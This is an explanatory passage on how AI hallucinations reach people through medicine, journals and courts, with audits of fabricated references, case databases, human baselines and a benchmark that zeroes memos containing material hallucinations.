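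In "Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis", researchers at Lille University Hospital and elsewhere tested how doctors respond to an extreme error, a model's plausible suggestion of a disease that does not exist. According to 山下 (2026), in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用*, an article on the Japanese site ITmedia News, 44% of residents trusted the invented diseases. This figure is the chance that a resident believes an invented disease once it is on the screen. Estimating how often patients are at risk would also require knowing how often models invent diseases in practice and how often a believed diagnosis leads to treatment.

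*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which well-written summaries of fabricated studies convinced acute-care doctors. Little in the text could have warned them, and the same was true for the NASA scientists who overlooked false citations until they had to answer a checklist question about them.

Records of actual injury are few. What's Up Doc's *Surdosages, erreurs de traduction... Quand l'IA se trompe sur les médicaments* (2026) reports that the French medicines agency was told of eight medication incidents that followed someone's use of an AI between 2024 and 2026, one of which required hospital treatment. These reports can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many people asked a model about their medicines in that time, and an incident is counted only if someone connects it with the AI and reports it. Professionals can also face consequences.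 What's Up Doc's *Pays-Bas : une généraliste sanctionnée pour son usage imprudent de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a Dutch GP received a disciplinary warning for wrong medical advice that resulted partly from not checking an AI's answers well enough.

### How inventions enter journals and court files

A reader who misses an error can repeat it in work that others then rely on. Researchers made up a disease called "bixonimania" and described it in preprints, and chatbots began presenting it as real. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in a *Cureus* paper, which was retracted after the hoax came to light.

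Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University searched the medical literature for invented references. Their letter in *The Lancet*, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, describes a program that scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. The program found 4,046 likely fake references, in 2,810 papers according to ThePrint. The table gives the share of papers with fabricated references by year, from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), and two counts of court cases.

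| Record | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Medical papers with an invented reference | 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| Medical papers with an invented reference | 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Medical papers with an invented reference | First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |
| Court decisions about invented content | Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Court decisions about invented content | October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The share of affected papers rose about sixfold from 2023 to 2025 and tenfold by early 2026. News reports often mention a 12-fold increase, but that figure probably counts references instead of papers.

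The audit almost certainly missed many fabricated references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the program checked only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a PubMed identifier. The other 23% were excluded. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could catch it only if the reference had another paper's identifier.

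The audit also does not measure harm. infoDOCKET's *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References* (2026) quotes a critic, Hosseini, who objects that the audit does not separate references essential to a paper's argument from minor ones. Hosseini considers inaccurate or biased citations of real papers the bigger problem, and those are much harder to find by machine. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers flagged for fabricated references remained uncorrected.

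The main record for courts is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It lists decisions in which a party relied on content that an AI had invented, usually fake case citations. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the December count of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. The October count of 2,184, including 1,492 cases in the United States, comes from Vaquill, a legal technology company.

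The count tripled in less than ten months. During that time more people were using AI, and publicity gave judges and opposing lawyers more reason to look up citations, so the increase doesn't mean that lawyers became three times as careless or their tools three times as unreliable. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the database can't be used to calculate how often such filings contain invented cases. It also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that a court noticed but didn't write about. An analysis of the American cases by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society omits a hearing at which judges questioned a lawyer about hallucinations, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.

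Fake citations are probably easier to catch in court than in a journal. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check every cited case, while journal reviewers rarely gain anything from looking up fifty references.

### What a fair human baseline is

People make these errors too, so a model's error rate needs to be compared with theirs. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

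Per 100 hard cases, the system made 17 errors and the physicians made 64. For the system's errors to do more harm in total, they would have to be nearly four times as harmful on average as the physicians' errors, or about 2.7 times as harmful on the emergency cases. That is possible, but anyone who argues that the physicians were safer on these cases would need evidence that the system's errors were that much more harmful.

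The result is less informative about medicine as a whole. Journals publish hard cases partly because they puzzled doctors, so 36% is not a physician's ordinary accuracy. A generalist with a baffling patient would also normally consult a specialist. The fair comparison is with whatever people would otherwise rely on. In a large hospital, that might be a specialist with their usual tools and colleagues. For someone at home who can't get an appointment, it might be a web search.

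If the doctor stays in charge, the hospital needs to compare doctors using the system with doctors working alone. Neither the 83% nor the 36% figure measures that difference, because doctors may reject a correct suggestion, or accept a false one as the residents in Lille did.

A pass mark is a weaker baseline. *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations* (Stefan, 2026) tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 219 questions from the European diploma. The models marked 86% to 89% of the answer options correctly, well above the pass marks of 67% and 73.5%. Hallucinations affected 14% to 20% of the questions, and misreadings of the wording affected another 23% to 31%. The examiners looked for hallucinations only where a model had got at least one option wrong, so they would have missed a false explanation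 of a correct answer. They also did not count hallucinations by human candidates, who might have made more.

Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier finding of about one error and four omissions per human-written note. With the instructions that led to the fewest omissions, their model's notes averaged about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions, but different people counted the errors in the human and model notes. In the company's own comparison, clinicians' notes had fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations than the model's. Since most major errors in the study were omissions, it isn't clear that the model's notes were safer.

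A better design has the same people mark human and AI text without knowing which is which. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* describes such a study at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed human and AI discharge narratives for the same 100 hospital stays and found them comparable overall.

### Scores that give no credit for a serious hallucination

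On most benchmarks, the strong parts of an answer can offset the weak ones. A legal memo that meets nine of ten criteria might score 90% even if it fails the tenth because it includes an invented case. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a benchmark of legal work, instead gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, meaning one serious enough to affect how someone could use the work.

Suppose one system's memos earn 90% of the points on average, but 15% of them contain a material hallucination. Another system's memos earn 82%, and 3% contain one. If a memo with a material hallucination scores zero, and hallucinations are equally common in strong and weak memos, the first system's average falls to 76.5% (0.90 × 0.85) and the second's to about 79.5% (0.82 × 0.97), which puts the second system ahead. This scoring suits legal work because a lawyer could face sanctions for one invented case, however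 good the rest of the brief is.

The rule has drawbacks. A memo with one invented case gets the same score as a memo with ten. A memo that overlooks the appeal deadline loses points only on that criterion, even though the client could lose the case as a result. Graders also have to agree on what is material, and specialists often disagree even about milder labels.

The rule also ignores how easy a hallucination is to catch. An assistant can find out in a minute that a case was invented, but someone has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support an argument. Evaluators could test this by giving lawyers the memos to check under normal time limits and counting the serious errors that remain.
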